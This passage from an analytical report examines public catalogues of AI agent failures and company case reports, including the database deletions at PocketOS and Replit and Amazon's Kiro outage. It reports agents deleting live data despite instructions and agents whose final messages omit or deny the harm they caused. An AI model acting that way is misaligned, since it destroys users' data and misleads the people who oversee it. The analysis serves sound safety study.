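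The totals differ mainly because the catalogues count different things. Of the 695 incidents in the Carnegie Mellon study, 453 involved a system whose user took part at every step, such as a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Only the other 242 involved a system resembling an agent that works alone. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 92 safety failures without an attacker. Subtracting their published subtotals shows that 44 of these involved machines, such as robots, that don't use generative AI. A generative system, the kind of AI behind office agents, took the action itself in just 38 of the 92.

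The catalogues also overlap, so adding their totals would count some incidents more than once. Telukunta and colleagues took 35 of their 62 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which is also one of the two databases in the Carnegie Mellon study and one of Cyera's sources. At least three of the five catalogues include the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared 20 incidents from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in the title, and found six in both. This overlap can be used to estimate the total number of incidents, much as biologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If the two databases were independent samples from the same pool, it would contain about $20 \times 16 / 6$, or 53 incidents, 30 of which are in at least one of the two sets.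 But both databases rely on press coverage, so they tend to include the same well-known cases, and 53 is probably too low. The method also can't count failures that never became public.

### The cause depends on the labelling rule

If an agent using an account with too much access deleted a live database instead of a test copy, Wang, Alam and colleagues would probably label the failure "wrong target", because they choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues might label it a boundary violation, because the agent did more than the user asked. Telukunta and colleagues classify a failure by the layer of control that could have stopped it first, which is usually the controls on the single agent. They acknowledge that this rule pushes incidents into that group, so their 84% figure for the group is partly a result of the rule.

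For a company, the most useful breakdown is of the 72 ROGUE-AI incidents that caused harm in real use. Of these, 62 involved no attacker. *Prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys instructions that someone has planted in a web page, an email or another source, caused only two. It was the most common cause in the full set of 199 incidents, but most of those cases were demonstrations by researchers. Among the 72, data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The agent acted on the wrong target in 23 cases, and in 21 it took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require.

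Those 21 cases are examples of a lost checkpoint. The count is probably too low, because the labellers chose this cause only when no other fitted. A person's approval might also have stopped some of the 23 wrong-target actions, which are not included in the 21.

The Carnegie Mellon study gives a separate label to 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. Of these, 54 involved agents with high autonomy. In some, the agent was too fast, as when a coding agent deleted the database and backups of the software company PocketOS in about nine seconds. In others, a checkpoint was missing. At one financial firm, someone tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The export needed no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

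In another 42 incidents, people tried to stop the system or take over and failed. In one, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. A working stop button could have helped there, but it would not have prevented a nine-second deletion. Only a control that acts before the deletion can do that, such as an approval step or an account without permission to delete.

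### What "24% harmful" measures

Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 81 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. It would be easy to read this as a 24% chance that an agent causes harm, but it is a share of reported events. It depends heavily on how those events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 |
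| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Researcher's demonstration | 78 | 1 |

In the first two groups, 83% of records involve harm, compared with about 1% in the other two. The overall share of 24% therefore mostly reflects how many weaknesses and demonstrations the registry contains. If researchers published 50 more harmless demonstrations, the share would drop to 21%, even though no agent had become safer. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involve real harm. Excluding them raises the share to 31%.

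The same problem affects the comparison between agents that needed approval for important actions and fully autonomous ones, so the registry can't show whether approval prevents harm. Harm occurred in 8% of the records with approval and 54% of those with full autonomy. But there are only 25 approval records, and 23 of them are reported weaknesses or demonstrations. The other two come from real use, and both involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for how events became public, the shares were 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. These figures aren't reliable either, because so few approval records come from real use.

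No catalogue records how many tasks agents attempt, so none can give a risk per task. To measure a failure rate, Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline and ran agents on them. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. When the researchers removed the suspected hazard, such as a test program connected to the live database, the rate fell to 1% or less. This is good evidence that the hazards contribute to the mistakes, but to estimate its own risk, a company would still need to know how often its agents encounter them.

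### How reports can rise while the risk per task falls

The number of reports, $R$, depends on how many tasks agents do ($N$), how often a task fails seriously ($p$), and what share of those failures becomes public ($s$):

$$R = N \times p \times s$$

In this invented example, agents become much safer while the number of reports rises sixfold:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
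| Serious failures per task | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Serious failures | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share that becomes public | 2% | 4% |
| Public reports | 20 | 120 |

If the risk per task falls by 70%, but agents do ten times as many tasks and more attention from journalists doubles the share of failures made public, reports rise sixfold. They would also rise sixfold if agents became six times as likely to fail and nothing else changed. Someone who sees only the reports can't tell these two cases apart.

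ROGUE-AI shows a rise of this size, from 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 to 77 in 2026 up to October. Agents did more work in that time, since the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. Some of the rise may also be unrelated to companies that use agents, because 28 of the 90 incidents without an attacker caused no harm in real use, and almost all of those 28 came from AI companies' own tests. Halamish and Tokarev also report a sharp rise from December 2025, after 27 cases in the previous eleven months. They link it to the spread of coding agents, which would increase the number of failures even if agents were no more likely to fail.

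Telukunta and colleagues' yearly count, by contrast, appears to fall in 2026. It rises from 5 in 2023 to 9 in 2024 and 37 in 2025, but had reached only 11 by the end of July 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 19, half as many as 2025. Telukunta and colleagues nevertheless describe the record as accelerating. The drop is probably due to incomplete data for recent months rather than fewer agent failures, because database editors need time to add incidents and companies may take months to publish a technical account. ROGUE-AI relied on web searches, which pick up new stories sooner. Incident counts in these catalogues are therefore poor evidence about trends, at least for the most recent year.

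### Which failures become public

Among Cyera's 137 cases of real-world damage, 65 are deletions and 23 are silent errors, such as invented records or tests that falsely passed. Silent errors could easily outnumber deletions in actual office work, because a wrong figure in a report may never be noticed, while a deleted database is hard to hide from customers and makes a good story. In experiments, reviewers missed about half of the errors or more, even when the errors were common.

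Silent errors usually enter a catalogue only after an outsider finds them. For example, an agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorised users and let unauthorised ones in. More than 170 applications went into use with this fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

Incidents may also go unreported because the agent's final message omits or denies the harm, and a user who reads only that message won't know about it. In ROGUE-AI's rebuilt incidents, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in 77 of the 136 runs where it caused harm, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did it in 18 of 49.

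The catalogues also leave out almost all failures that a control stops in time. Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report controls that work. If a manager rejects a payment to the wrong supplier, the company has no reason to tell anyone. Nobody can therefore use the reports to estimate what share of failures a reviewer catches. In 390 of the 487 registry records, the source doesn't mention how a control performed.

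Programmers discuss problems in public issue trackers, but accounts departments have nothing similar. Hasan and Biswas found 547 safety failures of coding tools in GitHub issues alone, according to Wang, Alam and colleagues. Coding agents account for 67 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents, compared with 17 for agents used inside companies for other work and 10 for payments and trading. Because coding problems are more often made public, these counts don't show that an invoice agent is safer than a coding agent.

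Openness can also make a company look worse. Anthropic's products appear in 53 ROGUE-AI incidents and OpenAI's in 50. Both figures include failures in the companies' own tests, so a company that tests or publishes less will appear in fewer incidents.

Halamish and Tokarev believe they see only a fraction of the real problem, partly because companies don't disclose exposed passwords or excessive permissions if they can fix them quietly. They base this on conversations with customers of Cyera, which sells protection and so has a commercial interest in the claim. It is still plausible, because a company gains little by publicising a mistake that nobody outside has noticed.

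### Few records include a loss in money

Halamish and Tokarev count 19 cases of financial harm among their 344, or about 6%, including runaway computing bills and losses from automated trading. Kumar and colleagues planned to sort records by size of loss but left this out of their analysis because too few sources reported it. In their published results, the other three catalogues sort incidents by cause or kind of failure and do not count monetary losses.

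The sums in individual incidents vary so widely that an average can be misleading. In one incident, an agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen for about $31. In another, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet mistakenly transferred funds that ROGUE-AI values at $441,000. The larger figure is uncertain, since two of the news reports that ROGUE-AI cites for the transfer give $250,000 and $442,000.

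Three of Cyera's cases involve the same loss, a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop. Halamish and Tokarev treat them as separate incidents, but the identical sums suggest they may be one story retold with different details. If so, the number of cases and the total loss are both too high.

To use the break-even condition, a company needs the average cost of an uncaught error. Public cases are a poor source for this figure because large losses are more likely to become public than small ones. They also tend to leave out staff time spent on repairs, which may be the main cost of an ordinary error. They can still help a company imagine its worst loss and decide which permissions to withhold from agents.

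### What aviation-style reporting would add

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, even if nobody was hurt. A similar system for AI agents could collect near misses, such as a wrong payment that a manager rejected, and errors that never reach the press. It would be especially useful for learning which checkpoints work.

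An incident reporting system for AI would not produce a failure rate by itself. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA merges multiple reports of the same event in its aviation reporting system, and warns that the reports can't show the total frequency of events or a stable trend. Aviation has accident rates because airlines also record how many flights they operate.

The reports would also need more detail than most public accounts contain. Wang, Alam and colleagues found that reports seldom name the model and version, or include the model's instructions and the information it received just before the harmful action. Wang, Zhu and colleagues want each record to show how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. For over-automation, the record should also include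 the money lost, the hours spent on repairs, and how many similar tasks the agent did in the same period.

A useful report about an invoice agent might record that it paid the wrong supplier $4,200, fourteen steps after anyone last looked at the case. It might also include that payments below $10,000 needed no approval, that staff spent six hours recovering the money, and that the agent paid 9,000 other invoices that month. Few companies would publish this under their own name, so confidentiality matters.

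Systematically checking a modest number of runs would give a better estimate of how often agents fail than thousands of voluntary reports. Suppose ten companies each had experts check 1,000 randomly chosen runs and report every failure. If they found 30 failures in the 10,000 runs, the rate would be 0.3%, with a range of about 0.2% to 0.4% from sampling error alone. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as a failure, because Reid and colleagues observe that researchers often don't agree on how to measure the failure rate of single agents. Public catalogues are better for finding the very rare disasters that such a sample would miss, because people report those failures.

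## Case reports from companies

Reports on single cases give more detail than a catalogue's few labels about what access the agent had, who could have stopped it and how the company explains the failure, but they mostly come from people with a stake in the explanation. Some of these cases are operational accidents in which an agent or its advice caused sudden damage. In others, a company replaced staff with AI and later reversed the decision.

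### Amazon's Kiro agent and a 13-hour interruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays this account from the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

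Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Neither side has estimated the cost of the interruption, though it was probably small if Amazon's description is right.

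The two accounts are largely compatible. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence, and the newspaper's sources also describe an agent with too much access. Either narrower permissions or a better action by Kiro would have prevented the deletion, so both can count as causes.

Amazon said the same thing "could occur with any developer tool or manual action." That is true, but an engineer with the same permissions might be much less likely to repair a live system by deleting it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish error rates for work done with and without them.

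After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The change is consistent with either user error or a fault in the agent, because a second reviewer guards against mistakes by both engineers and agents, though The Decoder thinks it is hard to reconcile with user error. Either way, Amazon decided that it had previously had too few checks.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. In its public reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was therefore disputing which part of the company was affected, but someone who read only the public reply could easily conclude that the event never happened.

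Both sides have possible motives. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, had set a goal of 80% weekly use among its staff. The employees spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't judge their reasons. One, a senior AWS employee, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If they were foreseeable, they were not what Perrow calls normal accidents.

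### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

On 2 March, shoppers on Amazon's website saw wrong delivery times. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI tool Q was partly responsible. On 5 March, the site failed from about 2 pm to 8 pm Eastern time, as Rooprai reported for Reuters. According to the internal documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders that day because someone had deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. The press reports mention no role for AI in that failure.

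Amazon publicly attributed the 5 March outage to "a software code deployment", but did not confirm either figure for lost orders in its published replies. If the figures are right, the outage linked to AI accounts for about 2% of the orders lost on the two days. Some shoppers probably came back later, so not all of these orders were lost sales. The much larger loss shows that a skipped approval can be expensive even when no agent is known to be involved.

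Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say which outage this was, but the 2 March outage is the obvious candidate. The engineer had relied on the tool to work out what to do, and this looks like the kind of error of commission that automation bias produces. By Amazon's account, its systems also lacked a technical safeguard, which let one team's mistake have a broader effect than it should have.

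*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting on 10 March. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The two versions alone don't show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing truth.

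| Question | Press reports | Amazon's reply | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many incidents involved AI? | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a pattern since the third quarter of 2025 | One of the outages reviewed, all from about one week | Yes, because the periods differ |
| Did AI write faulty code? | The Financial Times first suggested that it did, according to Amazon, and then corrected some of its claims | No | Possibly, because an "AI-assisted change" need not contain AI-written code |
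| Did AI help cause an outage? | Q contributed to the one on 2 March | The cause was "unrelated to AI" | Only on a narrow meaning of "cause" |
| Did Amazon add approval rules for AI-assisted work? | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval | No | No |

Amazon's statement that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to accept as written, because the company describes an engineer who acted on an AI tool's bad advice. With good advice, the engineer would presumably have acted differently. Amazon may mean that the fault most worth fixing was in the systems that let the mistake spread. That is a reasonable priority, particularly since an outdated wiki can mislead a person too, but it doesn't mean AI played no part.

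The disagreement over approval rules may be smaller than it looks. Business Insider described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, in which two people must review an engineer's work before any code change. As reported, this rule applies whether or not the engineer used AI, so Amazon could adopt it and still truthfully deny having special rules for AI users. The two-person rule does not explain the reported requirement for a senior engineer's approval. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, reportedly planned such a requirement, and includes Amazon's denial that the requirement exists. Amazon may have considered it without adopting it.

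Some commentary goes further than either account. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the senior reviews as fact, although Amazon denies them. The headline of Roytburg's article attributes the website's crashes to the wiki advice, but the reported cause of the six-hour outage was the unapproved change. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of the company, argues that mandatory peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages linked to AI* reports that Amazon denies that job cuts have increased disruption, while engineers say they are dealing with more urgent incidents. Both could be true, and no published figures link the layoffs to the outages.

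*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer as saying that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". This would explain how an AI-related error could go unnoticed, but it is one person's impression of colleagues.

### Deleted databases at PocketOS and Replit

PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. A coding agent made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. That single request removed the live database and the backups stored with it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS,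 wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission, but these could not block such actions. It also had access to a token (a kind of password for software) that granted much broader rights than a test task needs.

Railway's own design also lacked a safeguard for deletions made by agents. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread, a Railway employee explained that customers had 48 hours to recover a volume deleted through the website, but that a deletion requested by software was immediate and permanent. The thread concerned another customer, who had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did. Whether or not an agent made that earlier deletion, Railway learned from it that customers could lose data this way.

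During the 30-hour outage, rental companies lost access to customer records and bookings. Crane at first said three months of reservations were gone. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, according to Tom's Hardware. The published accounts give no total cost.

Crane blamed the agent, Railway, and an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. PocketOS also shares responsibility, because its agent could access such a powerful token. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly describes Anthropic, which only supplied the model, as Cursor's operator.

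Much of the coverage quoted a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it should have asked first. This is weak evidence of why it acted, as are other agents' accounts of their own work. The request it sent to Railway is a much more reliable record of what it did.

Replit's agent had caused a similar accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. It deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did. As at PocketOS, only an instruction protected the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Replit therefore accepted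 that its product should have prevented the accident, whereas Amazon blamed the way an engineer's access had been set up.

Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was updating a website with Claude Code when a set-up mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete. The agent deleted it, and AWS support staff helped him recover the data. Grigorev concluded that he had relied too heavily on the agent, because letting it both plan and carry out the changes had removed checks that should have stopped the deletion.

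In all three cases, the owners recovered data that had at first seemed lost. Cost estimates based on first reports of such accidents will therefore probably overstate the permanent damage. But recovery depended on someone still having a usable copy, which a company shouldn't count on. Separate test databases and delayed deletion limit the damage from an error even if no reviewer notices it in time.

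### A Swedish television season

A headline in October 2026 attributed the deletion of a Swedish television season to an AI agent, while the broadcaster attributed it to human error. The broadcaster's finding doesn't rule out an agent's involvement, because a company could call it human error whether a person deleted the files directly, gave an agent too much access, or told it to delete the wrong folder. Amazon also blamed user error for an interruption that involved an AI tool. An outsider would need to know which account sent the delete command and what software was using that account to tell these possibilities apart. Until someone publishes those details, the case is not evidence that an agent deleted the files.

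### Companies that reversed staff replacements

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting that it had not properly considered everything relevant to its business and that the roles were not redundant.

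The bank's admission was about staffing. The call system could have worked as intended and still left enough calls for all 45 people, though some commentators took the admission as proof that the system had failed. The bank reversed the job cuts but kept using AI in customer service.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

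Siemiatkowski's statement is close to an admission of over-automation, because he said that Klarna had sacrificed too much quality for savings. The figure of 700 people was an estimate of the assistant's workload, not a count of dismissals, so the statement does not mean that Klarna dismissed 700 people and hired them back. Klarna kept using the assistant while adding a way for customers to reach a person, and later in 2025 it said that the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 people.

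Ford's hiring of 350 experienced engineers is weaker evidence of a reversal. The number hired doesn't show how many jobs AI had taken or whether Ford stopped automating anything, though commentators have read the hiring as a sign that AI couldn't replace such people. The engineers may also work alongside automated checks and find the faults those checks miss. In that case, hiring them would support the argument that automation makes expert checking more valuable, but it wouldn't show that Ford had tried to do without such checking.

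Reversed job cuts can be better evidence of over-automation than accidents. Automation that causes occasional accidents may still be worthwhile, as Amazon's use of Kiro could be if the worst result is a few hours without Cost Explorer. A company that reverses job cuts has usually compared the new arrangement with the old one and decided that it went too far, though union pressure or bad publicity may also have influenced the decision.

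The two kinds of failure also take different lengths of time to notice. PocketOS lost its database in seconds, and the loss could be traced to the deletion request. At Klarna, more than a year passed between the first claims of success and the admission that quality had declined, and no single conversation caused the decline. Action logs are therefore much less useful for finding out whether a company has cut too many staff. To do that, the company would need to compare complaints, repeat calls and lost customers before and after the change. None of the three companies has published both such a comparison and the cost of its reversal.

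### From single cases to a failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. The PocketOS case shows that a single request could delete a live database and its backups, so other companies can check whether their own agents could do the same. A case also shows how large a loss can be, though larger ones remain possible. If the internal figures are right, a large retailer can lose 120,000 orders through a mistake that AI contributed to.

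Cases can't show how often such mistakes happen, even when the company's count is accurate. Roytburg reports four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week. Suppose these are the outages Amazon discussed, so that one of the four involved AI. If engineers used AI for 10% of their changes that week, AI-assisted changes were three times as likely as the rest to cause a serious incident. If they used it for 80%, AI-assisted changes were only one-twelfth as likely. Four incidents are too few to establish either rate, but Amazon could make a useful estimate by counting both changes and incidents over a year or more.

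## Losses established by inquiries, courts and insurers

Regulators and public inquiries can demand records that an organisation would never publish, and courts and insurers have to settle on a sum before anyone pays. Their figures are therefore more reliable than a founder's post or a leaked document. But most of them concern older software that followed fixed rules, so its error rates can't be used to estimate how often a language-model agent goes wrong. The figures are still relevant to agents because they show the effect of removing a human check from a process that is fast or handles very large numbers of cases.

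### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million on shares it had never meant to buy or sell. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

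Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that signal reached the eighth server, Power Peg started, and the counter no longer stopped it when an order was complete.

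No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had never required such a check for this system. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. If a check takes $100 of a technician's time, it pays for itself by reducing the chance of a $460 million loss by one in 4.6 million. Knight couldn't have known in advance which of many possible checks would matter, but a thousand of them would cost only $100,000.

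Staff had other chances to step in. Before the market opened, the system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and people generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which set off the old code there too.

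A person watching a screen would be just as late to stop an agent that moves money quickly. A limit that automatically blocks further payments would work against both agents and conventional software, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the cause. The fault itself is less comparable, because Knight's software did exactly what its code specified. Investigators could therefore reconstruct the failure from the code, but nobody can reconstruct an agent's choice of action that way.

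Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier accident, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, under 3% of what it had lost in those 45 minutes.

### Michigan's automated fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In more than 20,000 of them, the program decided alone, without an investigation by a trained employee, who could have contacted the claimant or the employer before accusing anyone of fraud. The agency has required staff to decide every fraud case since August 2015.

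A Michigan state review made public in December 2016 found that 93% of the computer's fraud accusations were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) describes this as the error rate for cases the computer decided, though the figure has sometimes been applied to every case. A separate review covered roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

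Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, but the two rates can't show how many. The agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so those cases may have differed from the rest.

In the second review, 72% of the reversals resulted from the way the agency estimated when people had worked. It averaged a claimant's wages over the whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her wages of about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed.

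The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging. The agency then reversed accusations based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't. Some of the reversed accusations may therefore have been true, so the 47.5% that the agency could no longer support may be higher than the share of people who were innocent.

Michigan Public reported that the state had repaid $5.4 million by December 2016. According to Bridge Michigan, the state spent another $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. Divided among the roughly 40,000 people accused, the settlement comes to $500 each. That average is a poor measure of their losses, since FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars. The state audit found that the agency needed to explain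 better why it was accusing people, and claimants who don't know the reason can hardly point out a mistake.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's welfare agency made nearly the same mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme compared the income people declared while on benefits with the income their employers reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the period of employment, often a full year. The agency then demanded repayment for any fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid. The law required it to use people's actual fortnightly income.

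The agency had compared these records for years, but only to identify cases for further checks. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a reprint of the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, describes the earlier process. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted each person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details. Robodebt shifted most of this work to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from five years before. The agency left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would reply online.

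By late 2016 the agency was sending 20,000 notices a week, about fifty times the earlier number of reviews. Trials had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected the system to use averaging on most of the rest. By 27 January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaged income, according to the commission's overview as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Some of these people had probably been overpaid, so the 76% is not an error rate, but the agency had no sound evidence of which ones.

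The government expected a package built mainly around this measure to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's estimate of the actual result at a press conference, recorded in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the cost of a further settlement, which a court approved in June 2026.

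| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971.4 |
| Estimated savings | −406.2 |
| **Net cost, as the commission estimated it in 2023** | **565.2** |
| Compensation under the 2026 settlement | 475.0 |
| Legal and administrative costs of that settlement (at most) | 73.5 |
| **Net cost including the 2026 settlement** | **1,113.7** |

The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, the 2026 settlement and an earlier A$112 million settlement, so it seems to count refunded and cancelled debts as losses. The A$1.1 billion figure is better for judging whether the automation was worthwhile, because the government had no right to the money it gave back. Neither figure includes the harm to recipients and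 their families, which the commission linked to suicides and didn't try to price.

The forecast savings were probably never achievable. The commission noted that the 20,000 files already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the overpaid money. Officers' time is expensive, so under the old process they had reason to pursue only strong cases. Automation cut the cost of sending notices in weak cases too, and a forecast that assumed similar returns from those cases was bound to be too high. A company could make the same mistake if it let an agent pursue every small discrepancy in its suppliers' accounts.

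### What the missing people would have done

Restoring a human check at the end of either process would not have been enough. In Robodebt's manual version in 2015, staff still relied on the tax office's figures when nobody replied. In Michigan, the agency reversed almost half of the reviewed cases in which staff had been involved. The valuable human step was collecting evidence, especially by asking an employer what it had paid in a given week. An approver who sees only an agent's conclusion and the data behind it is in much the same position as the staff in these two cases.

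Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging used in Robodebt might not be consistent with the law, and by January 2017 the press was widely reporting wrong debts. The programme still continued until late 2019, according to Services Australia, so detecting the errors was not the main difficulty. Part of the A$1.1 billion is therefore the cost of ministers and officials defending a policy they had been warned about, and an accurate error report wouldn't necessarily have stopped them.

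Errors made by fixed rules are also easier to repair. Once someone has identified averaging as the fault, the agency can search its records for every debt calculated that way. An agent may repeat a mistake, as the models that divided $40,000 wrongly did, but its errors needn't share a formula that anyone can search for. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. An expert could spot income averaging by reading the rule, but couldn't tell from an agent's instructions what it will do with an unusual invoice.

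### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the lower fare, but Air Canada refused his application.

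In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded a customer C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

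The chatbot in Moffatt's case only gave information, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Because the case depended on reliance on a misleading statement, the reasoning applies most naturally to an agent that tells a customer something false, and less readily to one that deletes a customer's records.

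The award also covers the loss of just one customer, who kept a screenshot and spent months pursuing a refund. If a chatbot gave the same answer to 1,000 people and each lost as much, their losses would total about C$650,000, but most of them might never claim. Awards can therefore greatly understate the cost of a small error that is repeated.

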